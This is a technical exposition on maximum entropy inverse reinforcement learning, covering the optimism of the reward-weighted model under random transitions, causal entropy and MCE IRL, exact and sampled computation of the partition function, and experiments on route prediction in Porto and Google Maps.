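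Levine derives the correction by searching for a policy instead of a distribution over trajectories. A policy π produces the distribution p_π(τ) = q(τ) Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ), in which q supplies the true transition probabilities. The aim is to bring p_π as close as possible to the reward-weighted distribution p. Since q appears in both, it cancels from the divergence:

KL(p_π ‖ p) = E_π[Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ)] − E_π[R(τ)] + log Z.

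Rearranging gives

log Z = E_π[R(τ) − Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ)] + KL(p_π ‖ p).

The first term on the right is the expected return plus the entropy of the agent's choices. It can't exceed log Z, because a KL divergence is never negative, and raising it brings p_π closer to p. The method is therefore a case of variational inference, which approximates a distribution by the closest member of a simpler family, and the first term is the variational bound.

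The best policy follows by working backwards. Let Q(s, a) be the reward for an action plus the most that the agent can achieve afterwards, and let V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)). In state s, the agent maximises

Σ π(a | s) (Q(s, a) − log π(a | s)) = V(s) − KL(π ‖ exp(Q − V)).

The best policy is π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), which achieves V(s). One step earlier, the agent can influence the next state only through its action, so Q includes the ordinary expectation of V: Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)].

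For the gamble, log Z is 1.55 and the best achievable bound is log(1 + exp(−1)) ≈ 0.31. The gap of 1.24 is the KL divergence between the two models' distributions:

0.731 log(0.731/0.213) + 0.134 log(0.134/0.785) + 0.134 log(0.134/0.002) ≈ 1.24.

No policy can close this gap, because none can win more gambles than it loses.

The direction of the divergence also matters. KL(p_π ‖ p) averages over what actually happens to the agent. Minimising KL(p ‖ p_π) instead would still keep the true transitions, but it averages over the lucky trajectories in p, so the resulting policy would gamble 79% of the time and lose 0.79 on average.

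*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) uses the same correction, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the optimism an artefact of exact inference. But variational inference alone does not prevent the optimism. Kandemir and Çelikok show that, for an agent unsure of the transition probabilities, an approximation that can also adjust the transitions again favours high-value next states.

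### Causal entropy

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, had already reached the same policy by asking what the agent knows when it acts. An agent chooses each action before it sees the outcome, so a model of its choices should condition only on what it has seen so far. Causal entropy adds up the uncertainty in the choices on that basis:

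H(A ‖ S) = Σₜ H(Aₜ | S₁, …, Sₜ, A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁).

If the policy depends only on the current state, the causal entropy is E_π[−Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ)], the entropy term in the variational bound. Ordinary conditional entropy, H(A | S), also conditions on later states. H(A | S) is zero in the gamble because the payoff reveals which action the agent took.

The Shannon entropy of the whole trajectory includes the environment's randomness. With a known starting state, it is

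H(S, A) = H(A ‖ S) + Σₜ H(Sₜ₊₁ | Sₜ, Aₜ).

The second term favours actions with uncertain outcomes, which is why Gleave and Toyer recommend causal entropy for random environments. If all the payoffs were zero, an agent maximising the trajectory's entropy would gamble two thirds of the time, since two of the three trajectories are gambles, while one maximising causal entropy would gamble half the time.

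But this explains only part of the problem with the original model. The general formula q(τ) exp(R(τ)) / Z also gives one half when the payoffs are zero, because q splits the gamble's weight between its two outcomes. The formula is risk-seeking only when the outcomes differ in value.

### Deriving MCE IRL

Maximum causal entropy IRL (MCE IRL) looks for the policy with the highest causal entropy among those whose expected features equal the demonstrated averages f̃. The Lagrangian is

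L(π, θ) = H(A ‖ S) + θ · (E_π[f(τ)] − f̃).

For fixed θ, maximising over π is the problem just solved, with the reward θ · φ(s, a). The solution is known as soft value iteration:

Q(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)),

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

The calculation starts at the last step, after which V is zero, and works backwards. For a known starting state s₁, the maximum of the Lagrangian is

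g(θ) = V(s₁) − θ · f̃.

The dual problem is to minimise g over θ. The gradient of g is the expected features under the policy minus f̃. Each round of fitting runs soft value iteration, follows the resulting policy forward to calculate its expected features, and moves θ in the direction of f̃ minus those features. This is the MaxEnt IRL procedure with V(s₁) in place of log Z.

The dual function g is convex because it is a maximum of functions that are linear in θ. Ziebart and colleagues describe the original constrained problem as convex, while Gleave and Toyer say it is not convex in general, because the two groups use different variables. Gleave and Toyer treat the action probabilities at each step as the unknowns, and these multiply along a trajectory. Ziebart and colleagues treat the whole product as the unknown, so the expected features are linear in it.

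Minimising g is equivalent to maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations only if the recorded transitions occur with their true frequencies. Suppose that 27 of 100 recorded choices are gambles at even odds, and that 19 of the gambles win. No policy wins 70% of such gambles on average. If winning and losing have separate weights, raising the weight on winning and lowering the weight on losing by the same amount leaves every prediction unchanged but keeps reducing g, so the weights grow without limit. Ziebart and colleagues point out that the constraints are achievable if the demonstrated averages also use the known transition probabilities. The 27 gambles then count as 13.5 wins and 13.5 losses. The record now determines only the average payoff of a gamble, because choices at even odds give no other information about the payoffs.

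### Reasons to believe the corrected model

The worst-case argument for maximum entropy extends to causal entropy. A forecaster predicts each action after seeing the current state, and an opponent chooses any policy with the required features. The MCE forecast has a log loss of V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, aₜ) at each step. Over a whole trajectory, the values after V(s₁) cancel on average, so the expected total is V(s₁) − θ · f̃ whatever policy the opponent chooses. As before, this means no other forecast has a lower worst-case loss. Ziebart and colleagues note that maximising joint or conditional entropy does not give this guarantee here.

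Economists have a separate justification. In the dynamic discrete choice models that Rawat and Rust survey, the agent maximises its expected reward exactly, but each action also has a random appeal that only the agent can see. If these random terms follow the extreme value distribution, the observer sees the same choice probabilities as in MCE IRL. On this account, the agent gambles in the 27% of cases where something the observer can't see makes gambling more attractive by at least 1, so these choices aren't mistakes.

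Ziebart and colleagues compared the two models' predictions on a simulated pursuit game. Three agents moved around a four-by-four grid, each with its own preferences for meeting or avoiding the others, and each move succeeded with a probability between 20% and 100%. The models learned from five trajectories of 40 steps and predicted the actions in a sixth. Across six versions of the game, MCE IRL consistently predicted better than the reward-weighted model. However, the simulated agents followed policies that maximised expected utility over randomly chosen time horizons, so the test was unlikely to favour a model of risk-seeking agents.

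Causal entropy also applies when the agent sees only part of the state, because it conditions on the agent's observations. In another simulation, a mechanic tested and replaced car parts until the engine started, weighing the owner's costs, the mechanic's profit and the time required. Even when trained on a tenth as much data, MCE IRL predicted the mechanic's actions better than a model based on how often the mechanic had made each choice before.

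### When both models agree

If each action leads to a single next state, then E[V(s′)] and log E[exp(V(s′))] are both just V(s′), so the two models have the same Q, V and policy. Multiplying the action probabilities along a trajectory gives

Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) = exp(Σₜ [r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)]) = exp(R(τ) − V(s₁)),

because every value except the first cancels or is zero. This is the 2008 formula, exp(R(τ)) / Z, with Z = exp(V(s₁)). Gleave and Toyer prove the result and include the condition that the starting state is fixed. If it is random, the reward-weighted model also makes favourable starting states more likely, which is another kind of luck.

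This distinction is easy to miss. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* assumes an agent that maximises expected return plus the entropy of its actions, but gives q(τ) exp(R(τ)) / Z as its trajectory distribution even when transitions are random. In the gamble, that formula implies that the agent gambles and wins 79% of the time, but an agent with this objective does so only 13% of the time. The 2026 textbook by Gammelli and colleagues also presents the original formula for random environments.

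### The risky shortcut

Gleave and Toyer illustrate the danger with an example called RiskyPath, simplified from Ziebart's thesis. An agent in state s₀ can go through s₁ to the goal s₂, or take a shortcut that leads to s₂ or s₃ with equal probability. The reward is 1 for reaching s₂ and −100 for reaching s₃, so the shortcut's expected reward is −49.5.

In the reward-weighted model, the risk of landing in s₃ lowers the shortcut's value by only log 2 ≈ 0.69, however bad s₃ is. With a discount factor γ, the safe route yields a reward of γ because it takes one step longer, so the model favours the shortcut when γ is below 1 − 0.69 ≈ 0.31. Even without discounting, it predicts the shortcut one time in three, and changing the reward at s₃ from −100 to −1,000,000 makes no noticeable difference. The corrected model predicts the shortcut about once in 10²² choices.

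This also limits what an observer can infer. Suppose the agent always takes the safe route and there is no discounting. Because both routes can reach s₂, the reward-weighted model gives the shortcut a probability of at least one third, whatever the payoffs for s₂ and s₃. To explain the agent's caution, the observer would have to conclude that the agent likes s₁ for its own sake.

### Is the original model closest to the true dynamics?

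Snoswell and colleagues defend the original model as the distribution closest to the true dynamics, since it minimises KL(p ‖ q) among those with the demonstrated features. But for a distribution that a policy produces, the transition probabilities cancel:

KL(p_π ‖ q) = E_π[Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ)] = −H(A ‖ S).

Maximising causal entropy therefore minimises the same divergence under the same feature constraints. The only difference is that MCE IRL restricts the search to distributions that a policy can produce. The original model has no such restriction, so it can be the closest distribution to q overall and still have the wrong transition probabilities. In the gamble fitted to choices and outcomes, it makes wins 17 times as common as losses, although the odds are even.

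Snoswell and colleagues also relate the original model to relative entropy IRL, which multiplies q by the action probabilities of a baseline policy. This changes which actions the model favours by default, but the transitions can still shift towards lucky outcomes. They also mention that the original model, unlike a stationary policy, allows behaviour to vary over time, but MCE IRL with a fixed number of steps has this advantage too.

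### Large populations and average rewards

MCE IRL also works for mean-field games, which model populations so large that each agent responds to the overall distribution of states but has no effect on it. Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, consider agents that maximise their average reward per step over an unlimited future. They assume the observer knows μ(s), the long-run share of the population in each state, and hold it fixed. This reduces the problem to a single agent, with the extra constraint that its policy must reproduce μ.

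The unknowns are the long-run frequencies of each state and action, ν(s, a) = μ(s) π(a | s). The causal entropy per step is

−Σ ν(s, a) log(ν(s, a) / μ(s)),

which is concave in ν, and the constraints are linear. For linear rewards, the dual is convex, and gradient descent with a constant step size solves it.

Flexible rewards are harder to handle. *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* (2025) uses discounting, which makes soft value iteration converge because each round multiplies the error by at most the discount factor γ. Without discounting, errors may not shrink, and adding a constant to every value doesn't change the policy. Alkır and colleagues restore convergence by assuming that the transition probabilities for all states and actions share a common part. They subtract that part, and the remaining probabilities add up to less than 1, which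 has much the same effect as a discount factor.

In simulations of malware spreading through a network and of consumers choosing products, the method recovered policies that closely matched the experts'. These tests assess the policy only in the population where the observer collected the data.

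## Computing the partition function exactly

Each round of fitting needs the expected features under the current weights, which are averages over all trajectories. The commute example has only three trajectories. But the average car trip in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) covers about 100 road segments, and a driver with two options at the end of each would have 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰ possible trajectories, too many for any computer to list. Each extra segment doubles the number.

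Dynamic programming avoids listing every trajectory by sharing work between trajectories that have steps in common. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) derives it from the distributive law, ab + ac = a(b + c). Suppose each of the 100 segments offers a choice between two parallel roads with exponentiated rewards a and b. The partition function is then (a + b)¹⁰⁰. Multiplying it out gives one term for each of the 10³⁰ trajectories, but computing it takes one addition and 99 multiplications. Real road networks are less regular, but many trajectories still pass through the same state, and the options from there don't depend on how the driver arrived.

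### Forward and backward passes

The backward pass starts at the destination and computes β(s), the total weight of all the ways to finish from state s. These are the backward messages from control as inference, without the action prior:

β(s) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) exp(r(s, a)) β(s′),

where the sum runs over actions and next states, and β is 1 at the destination. The forward pass starts at the other end and computes α(s), the total weight of all the ways to reach s:

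α(s′) = Σ α(s) p(s′ | s, a) exp(r(s, a)),

where the sum runs over previous states and actions, and α is 1 at a known starting state. Either pass gives Z, which is β at the start and α at the destination.

A trajectory that uses a particular step consists of a way to reach s, the step itself, and a way to finish from s′. The expected number of times that the agent takes the step is therefore

n(s, a, s′) = α(s) p(s′ | s, a) exp(r(s, a)) β(s′) / Z.

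For the commute, with the rewards fitted earlier and Z = 7/4, this gives:

| Stretch of road | α at its start | exp(reward) | β at its end | Expected uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home to exit, highway | 1 | 1 | 3/2 | 6/7 |
| Exit to office, highway | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4/7 |
| Exit to office, local streets | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 2/7 |
| Home to office, local streets | 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/7 |

Each highway stretch is 3 miles long, so the expected highway mileage is 3 × 6/7 + 3 × 4/7 ≈ 4.29. The expected local mileage is 2 × 2/7 + 4 × 1/7 ≈ 1.14. Both match the averages from the seven recorded commutes, so the gradient is zero and the fit is complete. If a neural network supplies the reward, the gradient still comes from the same expected uses, each multiplied by the derivative of that step's reward.

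The expected number of times a step is used is also the derivative of log Z with respect to that step's reward. *From Derivatives to Exact Sequence Substitution Effects in Dynamic Programming* (2026) shows, for hidden Markov models, that reverse-mode differentiation of the forward pass produces the backward recursion. Standard software automates reverse-mode differentiation, which is also used to train neural networks, so a programmer can write code for log Z alone and have the software compute the gradient.

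### When Z is infinite

If the roads contain loops and trips have no maximum length, there are infinitely many trajectories. Their sum can still be finite. Take a single state with a free exit and two loops that lead back to it, each with reward r. There are 2ⁿ trajectories with n loops, so

Z = 1 + 2exp(r) + (2exp(r))² + … = 1 / (1 − 2exp(r)).

At r = −1, Z is 3.78. At r = −0.5, each term is 1.21 times the one before, so Z is infinite even though every loop has negative reward. Z is finite only when r < −log 2 ≈ −0.69, the same threshold as in the earlier example with 2ⁿ routes of length n.

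One can also find Z by solving the linear equation z = 2exp(r)z + 1 instead of adding up the series. *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior* (2019) treats a small road network with loops this way. However, at r = −0.5 the solution is z = −4.69, which cannot be a sum of positive weights. Software that solves the equation will return this number without reporting an error.

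For a general network, let M be the matrix with entries

M(s, s′) = Σₐ p(s′ | s, a) exp(r(s, a)),

for all states except the destination, and let b(s) be the weight of going from s to the destination in one step. Then

z = b + Mb + M²b + … = (I − M)⁻¹ b,

where Mᵏb collects the trajectories with k steps before the last one. In the long run, each further multiplication by M scales the terms by its largest eigenvalue, λ. If every state can reach every other, Z is finite exactly when λ is less than 1. In the example with two loops, M is the single number 2exp(r). *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* proves the result for deterministic networks, except when λ is exactly 1. The terms then stop shrinking, so Z is infinite in that case too.

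Finding λ takes a lot of computation for a large network, but a quicker check can sometimes show that λ is less than 1. This is true if, in every state, the exponentiated rewards of the options other than finishing add up to less than 1. A network can fail this check and still have a finite Z. Suppose two side roads leave a central junction, each with a weight of 0.6 going out and 0.5 coming back, and the driver can finish from either with a weight of 1. The options at the junction add up to 1.2, but the two round trips have a total weight of 2 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6, so Z is 1.2 / (1 − 0.6) = 3.

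Discounting rewards can turn a finite Z into an infinite one, although Ziebart and colleagues write that Z always converges if rewards are discounted. In the two-loop example with r = −1, Z is 3.78 without discounting. With γ = 0.9, no trajectory has a return below −10, so the trajectories with n loops contribute at least 2ⁿexp(−10), and Z is infinite. The soft Bellman equation with discounted future values has a finite solution, but that solution is no longer the logarithm of a sum over trajectories.

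### Keeping Z finite during fitting

If all the demonstrations reach the destination, the weights that maximise the likelihood must give a finite Z, but a search for them can encounter weights that don't. Gradient ascent for the commute started with both weights at zero, which makes Z infinite in a network with loops because every trip round a loop then has a weight of 1. Even a search that starts with a finite Z can reach weights that make it infinite. The Google Maps researchers saw large jumps in the loss when rewards came close to zero, and controlled them with careful starting values, learning rates and stopping rules. They also proved that, for linear rewards, the set of weights with a finite Z is convex and open, so a step that leaves the set can always be shortened to stay inside it.

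Transport researchers use the same model, which they call recursive logit, and have the same problem. *Capturing positive network attributes during the estimation of recursive logit models* (Oyama, 2022) reports that they often include only unpleasant features, such as travel time, and add a fixed penalty for U-turns. Neither measure guarantees a finite Z, and the first makes it impossible to learn that people like something about a street. Oyama instead limits the number of steps in a trip, which makes Z finite for any weights. This limit made it possible to estimate how much greenery attracts pedestrians in a city centre, which the numerical problem had prevented in the unlimited model.

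Such a limit can change the predictions a great deal, as the expected number of loops in the two-loop example shows:

| Reward per loop | At most 10 loops | At most 20 loops | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| −0.5 | 6.8 | 15.7 | infinite |

At r = −1 the choice of limit hardly affects the answer once the limit is generous, but at r = −0.5 it largely determines the answer, so the researcher needs a reason for choosing one limit over another. Oyama's limited model fitted and predicted routes better than the original, probably because real pedestrians rarely walk in circles. Tran, Mai and Hoang (2025), in *Constrained Recursive Logit for Route Choice Analysis*, exclude trajectories for more concrete reasons, such as missing a deadline or running out of energy, and find that estimation becomes more stable.

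*Equilibrium-Constrained Estimation of Recursive Logit Choice Models* (Tran, Mai and Ha, 2025) avoids repeatedly calculating Z by treating the soft values as unknowns alongside the weights. For deterministic networks, it replaces each equation V(s) = log Σ exp(r(s, a) + V(s′)) with the requirement that V(s) be at least as large as the right-hand side. The likelihood falls as the starting state's value rises, so the two sides are equal at the best solution, provided the starting state can reach every state. The problem is convex, and a standard solver can find the weights and values together. On moderate-sized problems, this was often about ten times faster.

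It can't help when a model has no finite Z for any weights, as in an example from Tran and colleagues. The example uses the same junction with two side roads, but now a single feature raises the reward of every step on one road and lowers it by the same amount on the other. If the feature changes each step's reward by x, the two round trips have a total weight of exp(2x) + exp(−2x), which is at least 2 for every x.

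### The 2008 algorithm

Ziebart and colleagues computed expected visits as follows:

1. Give every state a weight of 1.
2. Update the weights N times with the backward recursion, where N is a large fixed number of steps.
3. Divide the weight of each action by the weight of its state to get the action probabilities.
4. Start at the initial state and follow these action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities for N steps, adding up the visits to each state.

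This is only approximate, because the reward-weighted distribution also changes the transition probabilities, but step 4 uses the original ones. Snoswell and colleagues prove that the result can be wrong, using a counterexample in which the starting state and every transition are uniformly random. The algorithm then predicts equal visits to all states, whatever their rewards. If there are two states, with rewards of 0 and log 3, the agent spends three quarters of its time in the better state under the reward-weighted distribution, but the algorithm predicts one half. A revised version from 2010 has the same error. Ziebart confirmed to Snoswell and colleagues that both versions are approximate, and most online implementations have copied them.

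For a real agent, one half is the right answer, because nothing it does can affect where it goes next. In the earlier gamble, the 2008 algorithm lowers the predicted chance of gambling and winning from 78.5% to 39%, which is what the model's policy would achieve under the true odds. But the policy still comes from the optimistic backward pass, so the algorithm combines the choices of one model with the outcomes of another. MCE IRL uses the same forward pass but changes the backward pass so that the two are consistent.

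In a deterministic environment there are no probabilities to distort, so the only error comes from using N steps instead of an unlimited number. This error approaches zero as N grows if λ is less than 1.

### An exact algorithm

Snoswell and colleagues compute the expected visits exactly by running both passes with the reward-weighted transitions. They allow trajectories of any length up to L, the length of the longest demonstration, so Z is always finite. With discounting, the weight of the rest of a trajectory depends on both when it begins and its length, so their basic version repeats the backward pass for each total length, and its running time grows with L².

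A padding trick removes the repetition. It adds an extra state, which the agent can enter from anywhere at no cost and never leaves. The algorithm extends each shorter demonstration with free steps in this state until all have length L. The padding changes no trajectory's reward, so Z and the expected visits stay the same. If rewards depend on states and actions, the backward pass becomes

βₜ(s) = 1 + Σ p(s′ | s, a) exp(γᵗ⁻¹ r(s, a)) βₜ₊₁(s′),

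starting from β_L(s) = 1. The 1 at the front is the weight of stopping now, so one pass covers every length.

The running time is then proportional to |S|² × |A| × L, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. On a grid with 16 states, the trick made the algorithm about 10 times faster, and on one with 64 states, about 100 times faster. This formula assumes the worst case, where any action can lead to any state. A road segment usually leads to only two or three others, so a program that skips impossible transitions needs far less computation.

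Exactness also depends on the arithmetic. A trajectory with a reward of −800 has a weight of about 10⁻³⁴⁷, which is too small for an ordinary floating-point number and becomes zero. The remedy is to store logarithms and add weights with the identity

log Σ exp(xᵢ) = c + log Σ exp(xᵢ − c), where c is the largest xᵢ.

For rewards of −800 and −801, this gives −800 + log(1 + exp(−1)) ≈ −799.69, and no intermediate number is extreme.

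### Tests on a frozen lake and in Porto

Snoswell and colleagues compared the algorithms on FrozenLake, a standard test problem in which an agent must cross a slippery four-by-four grid without falling into holes. They fitted rewards to 50 demonstrations by an optimal agent and repeated the experiment 50 times. Inverse learning error is the true value lost, summed over all states, by following the best policy for the inferred reward instead of the best policy for the true one.

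| Algorithm | Inverse learning error | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 55.2 | −133 |
| 2008 version | 634.0 | −336 |
| 2010 version | 596.7 | −365 |

The exact algorithm maximises the likelihood, so its advantage on that measure is unsurprising. Its lower inverse learning error is better evidence that the wrong gradients harmed the inferred reward.

Even the exact algorithm's error did not fall to zero with more data. The optimal agent reaches the goal in only about 82% of attempts because the ice is slippery. When Snoswell and colleagues removed the failed attempts, the error did fall to zero. We would expect this from a model that overestimates the chance of lucky outcomes, because removing the failures makes the data match that overestimate. Someone observing a real agent could not justify discarding its failures in this way. The experiment did not include MCE IRL, which should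 be able to use the failed attempts.

The second test used taxi trips in Porto, Portugal. The road network had 292,604 states (road segments) and 594,933 actions (turns). Strict filtering, which removed trips with loops among others, left 13,551 trips for training and 5,808 for testing. Training took about 8 hours on a 24-core machine. In the table, feature distance is the distance between the feature totals of the predicted and actual routes, and all figures are medians.

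| Model | Distance matched | Feature distance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact algorithm | 64.3% | 0.84 km |
| Shortest route | 50.5% | 1.00 km |
| 2008 algorithm | 31.4% | 178 km |
| Random weights | 27.1% | 220 km |

Snoswell and colleagues show that exact computation is feasible for a whole city. Their comparison with the 2008 algorithm is harder to interpret. Transitions in Porto's road network are deterministic, so distorted transition probabilities can't explain why the 2008 algorithm barely beat random weights. Its feature distance of 178 km implies that its typical predicted route was at least twice as long as the longest trip in the data, 29 km. The fitted weights probably made extra driving attractive, which suggests a problem with loops. Ziebart and colleagues had largely avoided loops in Pittsburgh by restricting the set of routes.

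### Larger networks

The Google Maps network has 200 million states, almost 700 times as many as Porto's. Even after the researchers divided it into regions and merged segments that offered no choice, training took 1.4 years of GPU time, spread over many machines, partly because the backward pass needs many rounds. Each round eventually multiplies the error by λ, so at λ = 0.99 it takes about 230 rounds to gain one decimal digit. Information also travels only one segment per round. The researchers reduced this work by starting from the reward of the best route from each state, which a fast shortest-path algorithm can find, and this made training 16% faster.

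Standard numerical software was less useful. A general-purpose eigenvector method gave accurate weights near the destination, but the weights shrink exponentially with distance, and farther away the errors were larger than the weights, making some of them negative. Directly solving the linear equations for the forward pass helped only on networks of up to about 10,000 states.

The final Google Maps model used soft values for a limited number of steps and assumed the best route afterwards, instead of summing over all trajectories. With a limit of 10 steps, it trained 70% faster than MaxEnt IRL and was slightly more accurate. In nine test cities, with the largest reward model, this hybrid predicted 50.3% of car routes perfectly, compared with 50.1% for MaxEnt IRL and 49.9% for the action model, which assumes the best route after a single step. For mopeds and scooters, the action model did better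 than MaxEnt IRL. As in Pittsburgh, the choice among these methods mattered much less than learning a reward at all, since a hand-tuned version of the fastest route predicted 42.7% of car routes.

### Where exact computation stops

Both passes need a list of states, and the list grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe a state. A robot arm with seven joints has seven angles and seven speeds. With only ten values for each, there are 10¹⁴ states, and a single table of β would take 800 terabytes. Ten values would be too coarse for most tasks. If the variables are continuous, the sums become integrals, which have simple answers only in special cases such as linear systems with quadratic costs.

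The passes also need the transition probabilities. An engineer with a physical robot or a simulator can try an action and see what happens, but can't look up the probability of every possible result. And the reward has to be a sum of terms, one per step, that each depend only on the current state and action. A penalty for arriving late, for example, requires the state to include the time elapsed, which multiplies the number of states again.

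*A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) calls estimating Z the main computational challenge for MaxEnt IRL in large or continuous domains. An algorithm can't visit every state in such domains, so the alternative is to estimate Z from sampled trajectories.

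## Estimating the partition function from samples

Importance sampling estimates a sum over all trajectories from a random selection of them. A program draws N trajectories from a sampling distribution m(τ) that is easy to draw from, and gives each one the weight

w(τ) = q(τ) exp(R(τ)) / m(τ).

Dividing by m(τ) corrects for how often the sampler produces each trajectory. The expected weight is Σ m(τ) w(τ) = Σ q(τ) exp(R(τ)) = Z, so the average weight over the samples, Ẑ, is an unbiased estimate of Z. This requires only that the sampler can produce every trajectory for which q(τ) is positive.

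The same weights estimate the gradient that fitting needs:

∇ log Z ≈ Σ wᵢ ∇R(τᵢ) / Σ wᵢ.

This is the derivative of log Ẑ. For a linear reward, ∇R(τ) is the vector of feature totals f(τ), so the formula gives a weighted average of f(τ) over the sampled trajectories.

If the trajectories come from running a policy π in the environment, m(τ) contains the same transition probabilities as q(τ). They cancel, which leaves

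w(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ).

An engineer can compute this without knowing the transition probabilities. In the commute example, the coin-tossing driver takes the three routes with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Their weights are 4, 2 and 1/2, so the expected weight is 7/4, the value of Z found earlier.

### Why the logarithm comes out too low

The log-likelihood contains log Z, and the logarithm of an unbiased estimate of Z is biased downward. The logarithm is concave, so an overestimate of Z raises log Ẑ by less than an equal underestimate lowers it.

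The error can be large. Suppose there are 100 possible trajectories, of which 99 have reward 0 and one has reward 10. Then Z = 99 + exp(10) ≈ 22,125 and log Z ≈ 10.0. A program draws 50 trajectories uniformly at random:

| Times it draws the good trajectory | Probability | Estimate of log Z |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.5% | 4.6 |
| 1 | 30.6% | 10.7 |
| 2 | 7.6% | 11.4 |
| 3 or more | 1.4% | 11.8 or more |

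The average of Ẑ over these cases is correct, but the average of log Ẑ is only 7.1. When the program misses the good trajectory, all 50 weights are equal, so the sample variance is zero and the estimate looks perfect. Chatterjee and Diaconis warn against judging convergence by the sample variance in *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015).

Missing the good trajectory also makes the gradient estimate wrong. Suppose that only the good trajectory has a certain feature, and that the demonstrations show the feature as often as the model predicts, 99.6% of the time. The true gradient is then zero. A program whose samples miss the good trajectory estimates the expected feature as 0, gets a gradient of 0.996, and raises a reward that was already right. If it keeps the same 50 trajectories, it will keep raising the reward indefinitely, because the demonstrated reward appears in the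 first term of the log-likelihood but not in Ẑ.

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, report that this happened frequently when they used small batches. They addressed it by adding the demonstrations to the sampled trajectories. Raising the reward of a demonstration then also raises Ẑ, so R(τ) − log Ẑ can't exceed log(N m(τ) / q(τ)).

### How many samples are enough

The ideal sampler is the reward-weighted distribution p. Every weight then equals Z, so one sample is enough. But drawing from p is the problem we started with, so we need to know how close to p the sampler m has to be. Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that the required number of samples is roughly exp(KL(p ‖ m)), and that a much smaller number is likely to fail. The result holds when log(p(τ)/m(τ)) doesn't vary too much between typical trajectories from p.

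In the example with 100 trajectories, the divergence is 4.56, so the rule gives 95 samples. This number is a rough scale and does not guarantee that the samples include the good trajectory. A set of 95 samples misses it 38% of the time, and a set of 300 misses it 5% of the time.

Divergences add up along a trajectory, so the number of samples grows exponentially with its length. Take a driver who chooses the better of two roads nine times in ten at every junction, and a sampler that tosses a coin. The divergence is 0.368 per junction:

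| Junctions | Possible trajectories | Samples, by KL divergence | Samples, by variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10⁶ | 1,600 | 20,000 |
| 100 | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁶ | 3 × 10²¹ |

The last column uses the older criterion, which requires enough samples to make the variance of Ẑ small. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains the gap between the two criteria. The variance depends on squared weights, so rare, very large weights dominate it, whereas the KL divergence averages the logarithms of the weights. The variance can be infinite when the divergence is finite. The paper also derives an error bound that shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the bound takes sixteen times as many samples.

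A better sampler needs far fewer samples. If it chose the better road eight times in ten instead of five, the divergence over 100 junctions would fall from 36.8 to 3.7, and the rule would give a sample size of about 40.

The number of possible trajectories matters much less. Chatterjee and Diaconis consider shortest routes from one corner of an n × n grid to the opposite corner, with a target distribution that makes all routes equally likely. Their sampler chooses between the two possible directions by coin toss at each step until it hits an edge, where the rest of the route is fixed. On a 100 × 100 grid there are about 9 × 10⁵⁸ routes, yet exp(KL) is only about 4, because the sampler's distribution is close to the target.

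### A quadratic approximation around each demonstration

One early method avoided sampling altogether. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, considered tasks with continuous actions, deterministic transitions and a fixed number of steps. They replaced the total reward near a demonstration with a quadratic function, which turns the integral for Z into a Gaussian integral with a known answer. Let u be all the actions in the demonstration, d the number of values in u, g the gradient of the total reward with respect to u, and H the matrix of second derivatives. Then

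log p(u) ≈ ½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log |−H| − (d/2) log 2π.

With a single action u and the reward −k(u − c)²/2, this is exactly the log density of a normal distribution with mean c and variance 1/k. The first term is larger when the reward peaks near the demonstrated action, and the second is larger when the peak is sharp. If the demonstration lies in a valley of the current reward, the logarithm may be undefined. Levine and Koltun therefore start with an artificial reward that creates a peak at every demonstration, and gradually remove it.

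The approximation assumes only that no small change would improve the demonstration. If a driver takes every turn perfectly on a poor route, the method can still learn from the turns. But it can't learn anything from the choice of route, even when the driver chose well.

In a navigation test with locally optimal examples, the method converged to the correct policy, but MaxEnt IRL on a grid did not. It also learned rewards for simulated robot arms with up to eight joints, or 16 state dimensions, with little loss of quality, while the grid version was intractable beyond two joints. On human demonstrations in a driving simulator, the results depended on the driving style. The policy learned from an aggressive driver averaged 158.1 km/h against the human's 158.2, but the one learned from a tailgater was 15% too slow.

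### Sampling with a fixed policy

Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used importance sampling to do without a model of the environment. They choose a baseline policy U and look for the trajectory distribution closest to the baseline's that matches the demonstrated features to within a tolerance. The solution has the usual exponential form, with U's action probabilities included in q. If the samples come from another policy π, their weights are

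w(τ) = exp(R(τ)) Πₜ U(aₜ | sₜ) / π(aₜ | sₜ).

The transition probabilities cancel here as well, whether or not they are random. (In a random environment, the target still has the optimism about luck described earlier.)

Boularias and colleagues tested relative entropy IRL on a racetrack with 5,100 states and on a 50 × 50 grid, with ten demonstrations each and a sampler that chose actions uniformly. On the racetrack, it did about as well as MaxEnt IRL with a learned model, although that model was given the possible next states. On the grid, the learned model was inaccurate and MaxEnt IRL failed to find the reward at the goal. Relative entropy IRL recovered a reward similar to the expert's from only ten sampled trajectories.

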